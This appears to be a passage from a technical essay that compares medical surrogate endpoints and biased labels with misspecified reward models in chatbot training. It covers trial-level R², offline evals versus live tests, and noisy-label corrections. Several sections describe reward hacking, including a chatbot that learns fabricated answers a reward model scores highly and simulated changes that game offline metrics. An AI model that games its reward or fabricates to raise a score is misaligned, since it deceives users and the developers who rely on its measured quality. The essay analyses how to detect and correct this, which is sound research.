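The problem in the middle row is probably the most common one for both unfair predictions and misspecified rewards. Sicker patients have higher medical bills, so lower spending goes with better health across patients. But spending on care reduces illness, so when a hospital cuts spending, its patients get sicker. Similarly, people who write the examples in a reward model's training data may write more when they know more, and a chatbot can copy the length without having the knowledge.

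The hospital column describes a hospital that changes its care to lower bills, but the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied only predicted costs. Nobody assigned race as a treatment, and a policy change didn't cause the gap in health between Black and White patients with the same score. The three routes explain why an intervention has an unexpected effect, so they don't explain that gap.

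Enrolling patients by their scores is an intervention, but the surrogate paradox still describes the problem poorly. In the researchers' test, the 3 per cent of patients with the highest predicted costs had 10.5 per cent of all active chronic conditions, whereas a random 3 per cent would have had about 3 per cent. So choosing by cost, though unfair to Black patients, was much better than choosing at random. A proxy can point in the right direction for a whole population and still divide the benefits wrongly, and a check for the surrogate paradox would not detect this.

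The chatbot column is loose in a different way, because a reward model's score is only a measurement. Changing a patient's blood pressure can change their health, but raising the score does not change the answer. The table therefore uses length, which is a property of the answer itself. To apply the three routes, a developer would first have to find out which properties of an answer the score depends on, which is easy for length and much harder for something like a confident tone.

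### How far can conditions shift?

A surrogate that worked in one trial may fail in the next because the patients or the treatment are different. Researchers have worked out conditions that rule out the surrogate paradox, but Hsiao and colleagues point out that a surrogate can violate these conditions without any paradox occurring. They also point out that researchers can test the conditions only in an earlier trial that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, whereas the decision depends on a new trial that measured only the surrogate. An audit of a reward model before training has the same limitation.

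Hsiao and colleagues therefore ask how different the new trial would have to be before the treatment did harm. They start with two curves from the earlier trial, one for treated patients and one for untreated patients, which give the average outcome at each value of the surrogate. Writing m₁ and m₀ for the corresponding curves in the new trial, and Y₁ and Y₀ for the surrogate in its treated and untreated patients, the effect on the outcome is

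E[m₁(Y₁)] − E[m₀(Y₀)].

The new curves are unknown, so a computer generates hundreds of random pairs that differ from the old ones by a controlled amount. It then calculates the effect for each pair using the surrogate values from the new trial. The *resilience probability* is the share of pairs with a negative effect, so despite the name, a low value is reassuring. The *resilience bound* is a low percentile of the effects, here the 10th. If it is above zero, at least 90 per cent of the pairs show a benefit.

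They tried this on two trials that compared three-drug with two-drug treatment for HIV. The outcome was the change in the amount of virus in the blood over 24 weeks, and the surrogate was the change in CD4 cells, a type of immune cell that is cheaper to measure. They had data on both for 830 patients in the earlier trial, but only CD4 counts for the 352 patients in the later one. The treatment looked harmful in 1.4 per cent of the random pairs, and the resilience bound was 0.41, so the paradox seemed unlikely.

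The answer depends on how far the curves can deviate. The setting σ² controls the size of the deviations, and θ controls how smoothly they vary. When θ is high, a whole curve tends to shift up or down together, and the deviations don't cancel when averaged over patients. The HIV result used σ² = 1.25 and θ = 2. By the paper's formula, σ² could be roughly three times as large before one pair in ten showed harm. With both settings at 5, the bound is negative. Researchers can't tell from a single earlier trial which settings are realistic, so they have to choose them. The method is most useful for finding how large a shift would overturn a conclusion, much as Fogliato and colleagues did with hidden reoffenders.

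If many earlier trials measured both the surrogate and the outcome, researchers can instead estimate the risk from trial-level surrogacy, which is how well effects on the surrogate predicted effects on the outcome across those trials. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues extend such estimates to subgroups, because a new trial with a different mix of patients may carry a higher risk than the past average.

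*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses an uncertainty that exists even within one trial. No patient both takes a drug and goes without it, so researchers never observe how the drug's effects on the surrogate and the outcome relate in one person. A trial can show the average of each effect, but it can't fully determine whether the two occur in the same people, which is the information missing from the example where both averages were positive.

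Liu and colleagues consider a range of relationships that fit the data and choose the way of using the surrogate that does best in the worst case. They measure success by how much the surrogate improves predictions of each patient's treatment effect, compared with ignoring the surrogate and predicting no effect. In the example with 60 and 40 per cent of patients, predicting no effect gives an average squared error of 0.6, while counting each unit of surrogate as one unit of benefit raises the error to 2.4. If harm of this sort is consistent with the data, the method gives the surrogate less weight, down to zero if necessary. This caution sometimes discards useful information. They also adapt the method to new populations, but they assume that only the mix of patients changes and that similar patients would respond in the same way.

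These methods would be harder to use on a chatbot, because training can produce responses that were almost absent from the audit. An auditor who sampled the fabricating chatbot's responses before training would probably see no fabrications. The other responses are worth exactly what they score, so the auditor would infer that a score of 5 means a true reward of about 5, when the real value is −5. Random curves that differed from the audited pattern by a point or two would never come near −5, so the resilience probability would be close to zero just before training made fabrications common.

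## How can a proxy be tested before decisions rest on it?

A single trial gives only one pair of numbers, a treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. If one drug delays tumour growth by four months and lengthens life by two, a doctor might guess that a drug with a six-month delay will add three months of life. That guess relies on a straight line drawn from zero through a single point. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) proposed collecting many trials and checking how closely their pairs of effects follow a line.

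In its simplest form, their measure of trial-level surrogacy is the squared correlation between the two effects across trials. With Δ̃ for a treatment's effect on the proxy and Δ for its effect on the target,

R² = Cov(Δ̃, Δ)² / [Var(Δ̃) · Var(Δ)].

A separate, individual-level R² measures how strongly the surrogate correlates with the outcome among patients in the same trial who get the same treatment.

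Buyse and colleagues tried this on 1,194 patients with advanced ovarian cancer, using the time until the cancer progressed as a surrogate for survival. They had only four trials, so they split the two larger ones by treatment centre to get 50 data points. The trial-level R² was 0.94 and the individual-level R² was 0.89. In a trial of a drug for age-related vision loss, with 36 centres, eyesight at six months was a much poorer surrogate for eyesight at one year, although both were measured with the same kind of eye test. The trial-level R² was 0.69 and the individual-level R² was 0.48. Splitting trials by centre is a compromise because the centres compare the same two treatments, so the analysis can't test whether the relationship holds for a different drug.

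A proxy can predict outcomes for individual patients but fail to predict which treatments improve those outcomes. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients who took drugs before surgery. Patients with no detectable tumour left at surgery had less than half the rate of relapse or death of other patients. But the trial-level R² was 0.03, so a drug that cleared more tumours was hardly more likely to improve long-term results. One possible reason is that doctors treat patients more aggressively after surgery if some cancer remains, which can make up for a weaker first drug. The 12 trials also compared very different treatments, and with so few trials the true R² could be as high as 0.25.

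### Testing changes to a chatbot

Companies that build products on language models usually test a change offline first, for example by having another model judge the new version's answers to a fixed set of tasks. They then run a live A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one. Live tests are slow, so companies would like to know when they can skip them. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) treats each past change as a trial and asks whether effects on offline results predicted effects on users. Checking that the judge agrees with people about individual answers isn't enough to show that they did.

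Nor does Prentice's criterion. Schultzberg proves that a proxy can meet it in every trial and still be useless for predicting effects. His example has four equally common kinds of change:

| Effect on the proxy | Effect of each unit of proxy on the target | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +2 | +½ | +1 |
| +2 | −½ | −1 |

Each change affects the target only through the proxy, as the criterion requires. But when a team sees the proxy rise, whether by 1 or by 2, there is still a 50% chance that the change does harm.

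A proxy can also fail Prentice's criterion when the effect of a change on the proxy perfectly predicts its effect on the target. Suppose every change raises the proxy and the target by the same amount, but through separate routes, and each user's proxy measurement is noisy. The criterion fails because knowing which version a user had still helps predict their outcome, even after we know their proxy measurement.

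### How noise hides a good proxy

Schultzberg's main example is a customer-support chatbot. The offline test measures how often a judge counts a reply as correct. The live test measures how often the chatbot resolves a user's problem without passing the user to a person or hearing from them again within seven days.

Nobody sees the true effect of a change on either measure, only an estimate. Suppose the true effects on the offline test have a variance of 4 across changes (in squared percentage points) and measurement noise adds 1. On the live test, the true variance is 0.09 and noise adds another 0.09. If the two noises are unrelated, they leave the covariance between the effects alone but inflate both variances in the formula for R². A true R² of 0.6 then appears as

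0.6 × 4/(4 + 1) × 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24.

Statisticians call this shrinkage *attenuation*. A team that didn't know about it might throw away a good offline test. Subtracting the known noise from each variance before calculating R² corrects for it. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected one 0.53. But a single corrected estimate was typically off by about 0.17, so the true R² remains quite uncertain even after 200 live tests.

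The subtraction also goes wrong if the errors in the two measures are correlated. If a company calculates both measures from the same user sessions, a lucky batch of users raises both at once, and the proxy looks better than it is. When Schultzberg gave the two errors a correlation of 0.5, a true R² of 0.6 came out as 0.98.

Removing shared error can be a mistake when the task is only to pick the best proxy. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) studied 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies, and found that the more shared error a correction removed, the worse it ranked the candidates. Proxies that shared more error with the target also tended to be better proxies, so the correction removed useful information. A company could therefore use uncorrected figures to choose a proxy, but it would still need corrected ones to decide how far to trust it. The best proxy may also differ between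 experiments. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) used 307 live tests of a recommendation system to build proxies, and found that the best one depended on how noisy the new experiment would be.

### Release, drop or test

Once a team has estimated the relationship, it can set a rule for new changes. Under Schultzberg's rule, the team releases a change without a live test if the chance that it fails to help users is at most 10 per cent, drops it if the chance that it helps is at most 10 per cent, and otherwise runs a live test.

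In the support example, the average change gains 0.5 points offline and 0.05 points live. If all the effects follow normal distributions, a change that gains x points offline has a predicted live gain of

0.05 + 0.093 (x − 0.5),

with a standard deviation of 0.216. To keep the risk at 10 per cent, the predicted gain must be 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or about 0.28 points. A change reaches that level when it gains 2.94 points offline. The matching limit for dropping a change is a loss of 3.02 points.

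| True R² | Offline gain needed for release | Released | Dropped | Sent to a live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even with an excellent proxy, more than half of the changes still need live tests. These figures also assume that the team knows the true relationship. When Schultzberg estimated it from 100 simulated past changes and set the limit at 5 per cent, a fifth of the resulting rules exceeded the limit. With 400, 6 per cent did.

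He then applied the method to real data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the target was the share of readers who clicked. The data covered 183 headline changes, and both measures were precise enough that noise could have lowered R² by only about a third. Even after correction for noise, R² was 0.023. The rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a scale from 0 to 100, so every change went to a live test.

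This result shows that the rule can detect a useless proxy, but it is only weak evidence against using language models as judges. Schultzberg chose a judge that assessed how clear a headline was, which is different from how clickable it was. A test closer to its target may do better. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong correlation between simulated conversations and live results at the bank Nubank.

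### A judge that is less accurate on one version

Collecting more data reduces noise, but it can't fix a judge that treats the two versions differently. Suppose the old chatbot gives a correct reply 63 per cent of the time and the new one 65 per cent. The judge has a *sensitivity* of 0.90, which means it passes 90 per cent of correct replies, and a *specificity* of 0.95, which means it fails 95 per cent of wrong ones. If p is the true share of correct replies, the judge passes

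0.90p + 0.05(1 − p).

Now suppose the new version writes in a style that the judge recognises less well, so the judge's sensitivity falls to 0.87 on that version alone.

| | Truly correct | Passed by an equally accurate judge | Passed by a judge with lower sensitivity on the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 63% | 58.55% | 58.55% |
| New version | 65% | 60.25% | 58.30% |
| Apparent effect | +2.0 points | +1.7 points | −0.25 points |

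Errors that are equal in both arms of an experiment only shrink the measured effect, here by a factor of 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85. If this factor is the same for every change, R² stays the same. But losing three points of sensitivity in one arm subtracts 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points, which makes a real improvement look like a loss. This is differential error, as with the blood test that read high only for women who took iron. Using more tasks would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer.

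Schultzberg suggests having people label a sample of replies from both versions to show how accurate the judge is on each. If a team knows only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity differ by at most three points between versions, an apparent loss of 0.25 points could be anything from a true loss of 3.8 to a true gain of 3.2. One known source of such differences is language models' tendency to rate their own writing higher. A developer who switches to the model that acts as judge could see a gain for that reason alone.

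### Does the next change resemble the last ones?

All of this requires the next change to come from the same population as the past ones, which Schultzberg calls the strongest assumption in his paper. That assumption failed in trials of drugs for advanced bowel cancer. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, the time until the cancer progressed was once an excellent surrogate for survival, with a trial-level R² of 0.98 across 10 trials. A later analysis of 22 trials found 0.46. By then, patients whose cancer had progressed could go on to other effective drugs, so their survival depended less on the first drug.

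Mixing different kinds of change can also make a proxy and its target look related when they are unrelated within each kind. Suppose one kind of change lowers both the proxy and the target by 3 points on average, and another raises both by 3. Within each kind, the two effects are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. If a team pools equal numbers of each kind, each variance becomes 10 and the covariance becomes 9, so R² is 0.81. The proxy looks very good, even though it can't predict differences between changes of the same kind. Benchmarks carry this risk when developers validate them on models of very different ability and then use them to judge small edits to one product.

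In a more realistic simulation, Schultzberg pooled two kinds of change, one with an R² of 0.72 and the other with an R² of 0.02, and the pool had an R² of 0.27. When he applied the pooled rule to the weaker kind, 10.6 per cent of the released changes failed to help, above the limit of 5 per cent. Teams should therefore decide which changes belong together before they look at the results. Splitting changes into groups leaves fewer past changes in each, and the Upworthy data had only 9 to 27 per group, too few to learn much about any group.

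Past records may also be unrepresentative because many companies run live tests only on changes that have already passed an informal offline check. This narrows the range of offline effects, so the usual correction may subtract more noise than the remaining variation contains. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the estimated R² is then 1 when the true value is 0.6. A team can fix this if it knows what the earlier check was, but many teams won't know.

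### Outcomes that nobody records

A decision can also determine which outcomes can be observed. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) explains it with loans. If a loan officer approved an applicant whom an AI system would refuse, the lender can look up whether that person repaid, but if the officer refused someone whom the system would approve, there is no loan and so no repayment record.

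Lakkaraju and colleagues partly avoid the problem by using differences in leniency between judges. They begin with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, whose outcomes are known. An algorithm then picks the riskiest of these defendants to detain until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and the researchers compare the results. D'Amour describes newer work that narrows the uncertainty further by combining both arms of a randomised trial. Some uncertainty always remains about people the AI system would accept but the human decision-makers refused.

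Statistical adjustment can't fill this gap if people with certain characteristics are always refused. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that these people never appear in the labelled data, so a model can only extrapolate to them. It is also hard to adjust for things a judge noticed but didn't write down. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that in this case the data give only a range of possible answers, and only for certain ways of scoring errors.

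A company that adopts Schultzberg's rule creates a similar gap in its records, because it stops running live tests on the changes it releases or drops. Its position is somewhat better than the court's, since it knows exactly why it skipped each test. If the old relationship continues above the threshold, the company can estimate it from the changes it does test. But it can't check whether the relationship continues. Schultzberg proves that the results of the remaining tests are compatible with any failure rate among released changes, from zero to 100 per cent.

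The solution is to audit the rule by continuing to test a random sample of the changes it would release. Schultzberg simulated a case of reward hacking in which, from the seventh period on, offline gains above 2 points made the live outcome worse. Without audits, the company released about 19 changes per period and 31 per cent of them failed to help, three times the promised rate. The remaining live tests detected the problem in only 1.7 per cent of simulations. When the company audited 40 per cent of releases, it detected the problem in 96 per cent of simulations, typically within three or four periods.

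An audit rate of 40 per cent is high, but each audit has little downside because most users can have the new version while a small group keeps the old one. Random audits have greater downsides in other fields. A lender would have to approve some applicants it expects to default, and a court would have to release some defendants it considers dangerous. Random audits sample the system's current behaviour, so they can catch errors that have moved outside a fixed set of test cases.

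### AI predictions in place of patients' outcomes

Medical researchers have begun to use AI predictions as surrogates in trials. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that predicts heart failure from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Suppose a patient has one ECG before treatment and another two years later. The model uses the first to predict the risk of heart failure seven years ahead and the second to predict it five years ahead, so both predictions are for the same date. The difference between them estimates the treatment's effect.

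A model's prediction from an ECG can stand in for heart failure only if the treatment's whole effect on heart failure shows up in the ECG, and in the same way as in the untreated patients the model learned from. A model could predict heart failure very accurately in untreated patients and still miss the effect of a drug that works in a way the ECG doesn't show. Dean and colleagues note that nobody can test this assumption without seeing outcomes in treated patients. When the assumption is doubtful, they record the real outcome for a small number of patients and use it to correct the predictions. The assumption is safer when AI only automates a measurement that doctors already accept. US regulators have approved one such system, AIM-MASH, which assesses tissue samples for a form of liver disease.

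Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, combine several early measurements into one surrogate. They look for a combination on which the treatment's effect matches its effect on the outcome for each type of patient. The usual method picks the combination that best predicts the outcome, which can mislead when the measurements and the outcome share a cause. Their surrogates predicted effects better than established methods did, but the approach still assumes that Prentice's criterion holds and that the relationships carry over to the new trial.

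Language models can also stand in for the people in an experiment. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, tried this with the Upworthy headlines, and the model's raw answers recovered only 39 per cent of the effect on human readers. Calibrating the answers against human data closed the gap. A researcher can check the calibration by comparing predicted and actual averages in each arm of a past experiment. Passing that check doesn't guarantee the calibration will hold for a new kind of treatment, where replacing people would save the most.

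### What a cost label or a training reward would need

A hospital that judged its care programmes by how much they saved could test that proxy with Buyse and colleagues' method. It would need many trials of such programmes that each measured both spending and health. It should also estimate the relationship between the two separately for each group of patients, because a surrogate that works for one subgroup may fail for another, as *SurroPilot* (2026) warns. Only 12 per cent of patients in Obermeyer's study were Black, so a single estimate for all patients would mostly describe White patients.

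But a trial-level R² can't test the algorithm in that study, because no treatment caused the disparity. To find the disparity, an auditor needs a good measure of health for a random sample of Black and White patients at each score, including those who never came in for blood tests. So random audits apply more directly to a cost label than trial-level surrogacy does.

For a training reward, each training run is an intervention. A developer would need a record of many runs, showing how much each one raised the score and how much it raised quality as judged by people. That record may mislead if the next run applies more optimisation pressure than any run in it. In the example of the chatbot that sometimes fabricates, every run up to a pressure of 0.5 improves both the score and the true reward. At 0.5, the score has gained 0.55 points and the true reward 0.36. Training at a pressure of 2 raises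 the score by 4.67 points. A developer who extended the earlier pattern would expect the true reward to rise by about 3 points, but it falls by 4.5.

Past runs can't reveal this unless some of them applied equal pressure. A new audit can, because a random sample of 100 responses after training at a pressure of 1 would contain about 16 fabrications.

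## Which corrections work in both settings?

When an audit reveals that a proxy is wrong, people can try three remedies. If they know how often the label or reward is wrong, they can allow for the errors during training. If they have several imperfect measures, they can combine them. They can also pay for better labels where they trust the existing ones least. Researchers have tried versions of all three on both labels and rewards, so we can check whether the two fields can share them.

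### Correcting for known error rates

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, changed the penalty that a model pays for a wrong prediction. Suppose doctors miss 30 per cent of the people who have a disease and wrongly diagnose 10 per cent of those who don't. In the notation used above for verifiers, ρ⁻ is 0.3 and ρ⁺ is 0.1. Write L(ill) for the penalty a prediction deserves if the patient is ill, and L(healthy) for the penalty it deserves if the patient is healthy. For a patient with a diagnosis, the corrected penalty is

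[(1 − ρ⁺) L(ill) − ρ⁻ L(healthy)] / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻).

For a patient without a diagnosis, it is

[(1 − ρ⁻) L(healthy) − ρ⁺ L(ill)] / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻).

If a wrong prediction normally costs 1 and a right one costs 0, the formulas give these penalties:

| Prediction | Penalty if the patient has a diagnosis | Penalty if not | Average over ill patients | Average over healthy patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
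| Ill | −0.5 | 1.17 | 0 | 1 |
| Healthy | 1.5 | −0.17 | 1 | 0 |

The individual penalties look odd, and some are negative, but on average they equal the penalties that the true labels would give.

The correction can reverse a decision. In a group of patients with the same symptoms, 60 per cent might be ill but only 46 per cent have a diagnosis, so a model trained on the raw records would predict that they are healthy. With the corrected penalties, the average penalty is 0.40 for predicting "ill" and 0.60 for predicting "healthy", which are the true error rates. Natarajan and colleagues also justify a simpler method that moves the cut-off. In this example, the model should predict illness whenever the chance of a diagnosis is above 40 per cent, instead of 50.

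For both methods, the error rates must be known, or at least well estimated, and must add up to less than 1. Both also assume that doctors are equally likely to miss any ill patient, whatever the symptoms. This is a strong assumption, since doctors probably miss mild cases more often.

*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) relaxes this assumption slightly by giving each group its own error rates. This covers the earlier case where doctors miss more illness in women than in men. The paper also shows that imposing a fairness rule without correcting the errors can make a model less accurate for both groups. In a standard set of census data, Wang, Liu and Levy flipped 30 per cent of the women's labels and left the men's alone. They then required the model to identify the same share of positive labels in each group. Accuracy fell from 92 to 88 per cent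 for women and from 80 to 73 per cent for men. Some women with a positive label are really negative, so a good model classifies them as negative and appears to be missing positives among women. The easiest way to close this apparent gap is to make the model worse at telling positives from negatives in both groups.

Wang, Liu and Levy correct both the penalty and the fairness rule, but the corrected rule is less reliable. It relies on the assumption that once we know a person's recorded label, knowing their true label doesn't help us guess the model's prediction. That will often be false. Among people without a diagnosis, those who are actually ill tend to have more symptoms, so a model that uses symptoms will give them higher scores. The corrected penalty doesn't need this assumption.

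### The same formula for rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) applied Natarajan's formula to rewards. Suppose a verifier rejects 30 per cent of right answers and accepts 10 per cent of wrong ones. The corrected reward is 1.5 for a pass and −0.17 for a fail, so right answers receive 1 on average and wrong answers receive 0. On five Atari games with an error rate of 30 per cent, the correction raised the average score by 81 per cent.

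The correction makes rewards more variable. Wang, Liu and Li's upper limit on the data needed to find a good policy grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)², which is about 2.8 in this example. They also assume that the error rates are the same in every situation. They can estimate those rates by collecting several rewards for the same action in the same situation and treating the most common one as the truth. But this works only if the true reward never varies, and it fails if the verifier makes the same mistake every time, because the most common reward is then wrong.

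For a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, this correction changes less than it seems to. It turns the verifier's reward R̃ into

(R̃ − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻).

This correction subtracts one constant and divides by another, so it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged but restores the size of the differences between them. Without it, the reward for a right answer exceeds the reward for a wrong one by only 0.6 on average, and the penalty for straying from the starting policy restrains training more than the developer intended. Many training methods also rescale rewards among the answers to each prompt. According to Gupta and Joshi, rescaling would cancel the correction, so researchers apply the correction afterwards.

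In the medical example, the same formula changed the decision because missed diagnoses make the prediction "healthy" look right too often. The verifier's errors, by contrast, depend only on whether an answer is right, so every wrong answer is equally likely to be marked right.

Human preferences can also contain flipped labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each recorded choice between two responses is the reverse of the true preference with probability ε. If L₁ is the usual training loss for the recorded choice and L₂ is the loss for the opposite choice, the corrected loss is

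[(1 − ε) L₁ − ε L₂] / (1 − 2ε).

This is Natarajan's formula with both error rates set to ε. Natarajan is an author of both papers. After the researchers added noise to the preferences, the method did better than ordinary direct preference optimisation on film reviews and on a set of dialogues from Anthropic. The theory requires a known ε below one half, but in practice the researchers chose it by cross-validation, trying several values and comparing the results on held-out data.

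A single flip rate poorly describes the biases that matter most. Suppose people choose the better answer 90 per cent of the time when it is longer, but only 40 per cent of the time when it is shorter. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, 35 per cent of all choices are wrong. With ε = 0.35, the correction treats an observed share p as if it were (p − 0.35)/0.3. For pairs where the better answer is shorter, it turns 40 per cent into 17 per cent. The correction therefore makes the bias towards length worse, even though the developer knows the average error rate exactly.

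*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) gives each pair its own flip rate. The method ignores pairs with an estimated rate of one half. Above one half, it trains on the opposite preference, but if the model being trained is confident in the recorded choice, the pair has almost no influence. With accurate rates, this could fix the length example, but someone would first have to work out which pairs people misjudge.

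Gupta and Joshi describe recent attempts to correct verifiers. One method needs only the false-negative rate, which it estimates during training by sending about 10 per cent of rejected answers to a small checking model. When the verifier rejected right answers because of their format, the method raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, it gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule. The correction failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates. Nobody has tested these corrections against errors that a policy can learn to exploit, such as a verifier that accepts any answer containing a certain word.

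Loss correction works in both fields, but it suits biased labels better than misspecified rewards. A hospital usually knows which group a patient belongs to, and can estimate each group's error rate if it has some accurate labels. Chatbot developers often don't know which features of an answer the errors depend on.

### Combining several measures

A hospital that doesn't trust its cost records can also look at diagnoses and blood tests. Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, tried this on the data that Obermeyer's team released. They couldn't run the commercial algorithm, so they built a substitute whose ranking of patients had a correlation of 0.82 with the original ranking.

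They first tried to make the cost predictions fair by including race when fitting the model, then making predictions as if every patient were Black. Two patients who differed only in race therefore got the same score. At a given score, the racial gap in chronic conditions shrank only slightly.

They then built a *latent-variable model* that treats health as a hidden quantity influencing eight measurements: total cost, avoidable cost, the number of active chronic conditions, and tests for blood pressure, blood sugar, anaemia, kidney function and cholesterol. When they predicted this hidden quantity instead of cost, the gap largely disappeared.

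A model can learn about something that nobody has measured because the measurements are correlated. Suppose three measurements each reflect health plus an error of their own, and the errors are unrelated. The measurements are then correlated only because they all reflect health. If r₁₂ is the correlation between the first two, and so on, the first measurement's squared correlation with health is

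r₁₂ r₁₃ / r₂₃.

If every pair has a correlation of 0.64, each measurement has a correlation of 0.8 with health.

The test of this model was not independent, because the number of chronic conditions was both the benchmark and one of the eight measurements. Boeschoten and colleagues also found that the number of chronic conditions differed strongly by race among patients with the same estimated health, so either the count or the health estimate is wrong for at least one group. They estimated that care for White patients cost 22 per cent more than care for equally healthy Black patients. This agrees with Obermeyer's finding, although a note to the paper's results table implies the opposite direction.

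### Errors that all the measures share

The calculation goes wrong if the measurements share an error. Bills and diagnoses, for example, both depend partly on access to care. Suppose 64 per cent of the variation in each measurement comes from health, 16 per cent from access to care and 20 per cent from an error of its own. Any two measurements then have a correlation of 0.80, and the model gives each measurement a correlation of 0.89 with health, when the true figure is 0.8. A fifth of the variation in the model's health variable comes from access to care. More measurements of the same kind would average out their separate errors, but a group with poor access would still look healthier than it is. Blood tests help because their results don't depend on access in this way.

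Combining several reward models has the same weakness. In an *ensemble*, a developer trains several reward models and averages their scores, or lowers a response's score when the models disagree. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, note that ensembles make rewards more robust, but that training and running several large models is expensive.

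The developer whose reward model gave fabrications a score of +5 could train five reward models instead of one. If one of the five scored fabrications at −5, using the lowest score would solve the problem. But if all five learned from the same data, with almost no fabrications in it, they might all give +5. The developer would then see no disagreement between the models, and averaging their scores would still give +5.

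Language models from different companies also share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, k judges are worth about

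k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0 per cent of the items, and its best member was right on 71.8 per cent. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when those methods used the correct answers.

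Kohli studied panels that evaluate text, not ensembles that train a chatbot, and the results could be better or worse in training. Gupta and Joshi mention a method that accounts for judges' shared errors. It beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but nobody has tested it in training either.

Duan and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation than an ensemble and resembles the latent-variable model of health. They treat each reward as a sum of hidden factors, none of which can be negative, and encourage the reward model to use only a few. They report that this makes the reward harder to exploit. But the reward model learns all its factors from one source, people's choices between responses, whereas Boeschoten and colleagues used bills, diagnoses and blood tests. If people consistently prefer longer answers, length could be one of the few factors that the reward model keeps.

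### Buying better labels where errors are likely

A better measure can remove an error that all the existing measures share, but combining those measures can't. Good labels are expensive, so it helps to know where to spend money on them.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a tool that compares possible labels using a small sample. It trains a network to compress and rebuild patients' data, then measures how the network's error changes as it is trained on more patients from each group. Each group gets a number, which is higher if its data are harder to learn. If a label picks out similar patients in both groups, their numbers should be close.

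A test of AEquity used 1,024 patients from the health-cost data, half of them Black and half White. Among patients at high risk according to total cost, the two groups' AEquity values differed by 0.47. With chronic conditions as the label, the difference was no longer statistically significant. AEquity therefore pointed to the same label that Obermeyer's team had favoured, using only 3 per cent of the data. Among lower-risk patients, some difference remained with every label.

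AEquity checks whether a label selects similar patients, not whether it measures their health. A label that missed the same illness in both groups could pass, and an accurate label could fail if the sickest Black and White patients had different diseases. Gulamali and colleagues accept that someone still has to obtain more accurate labels after the tool finds a distorted one. They couldn't look for label bias in their chest X-ray data because no better labels were available.

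Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, calculates how much it helps to know where the feedback is unreliable. Suppose the doubtful cases make up a share α of prompts, and a label there identifies the better answer with probability ½ + ε. (Here ε is an advantage over guessing, not a flip rate.) If a developer can recognise these cases, a majority vote over

T = ln(γ/η) / (2ε²)

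labels reduces the expected loss to η, where γ is the loss from choosing the wrong policy.

For example, suppose 1 per cent of prompts are doubtful cases, each label is right 60 per cent of the time, and the developer wants to cut the loss to a tenth of γ. A developer who can recognise the doubtful cases needs about 115 labels, while one who can't needs at least 1,130 by the paper's lower bound. Recognising the cases reduces the labels needed but not the searching, since finding 115 doubtful prompts means looking through about 11,500.

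Gaikwad calls the feedback in these cases biased, but the majority vote works only if the labels are right more often than wrong. If the new labels had the same bias as the old ones and were right only 40 per cent of the time, the vote would usually choose the worse policy, and buying more labels would make that mistake more likely. So the developer needs a better source of labels as well as a way to recognise doubtful cases. AEquity offers some help in finding better labels, but it assesses a label for a whole group and doesn't identify individual patients with wrong records.

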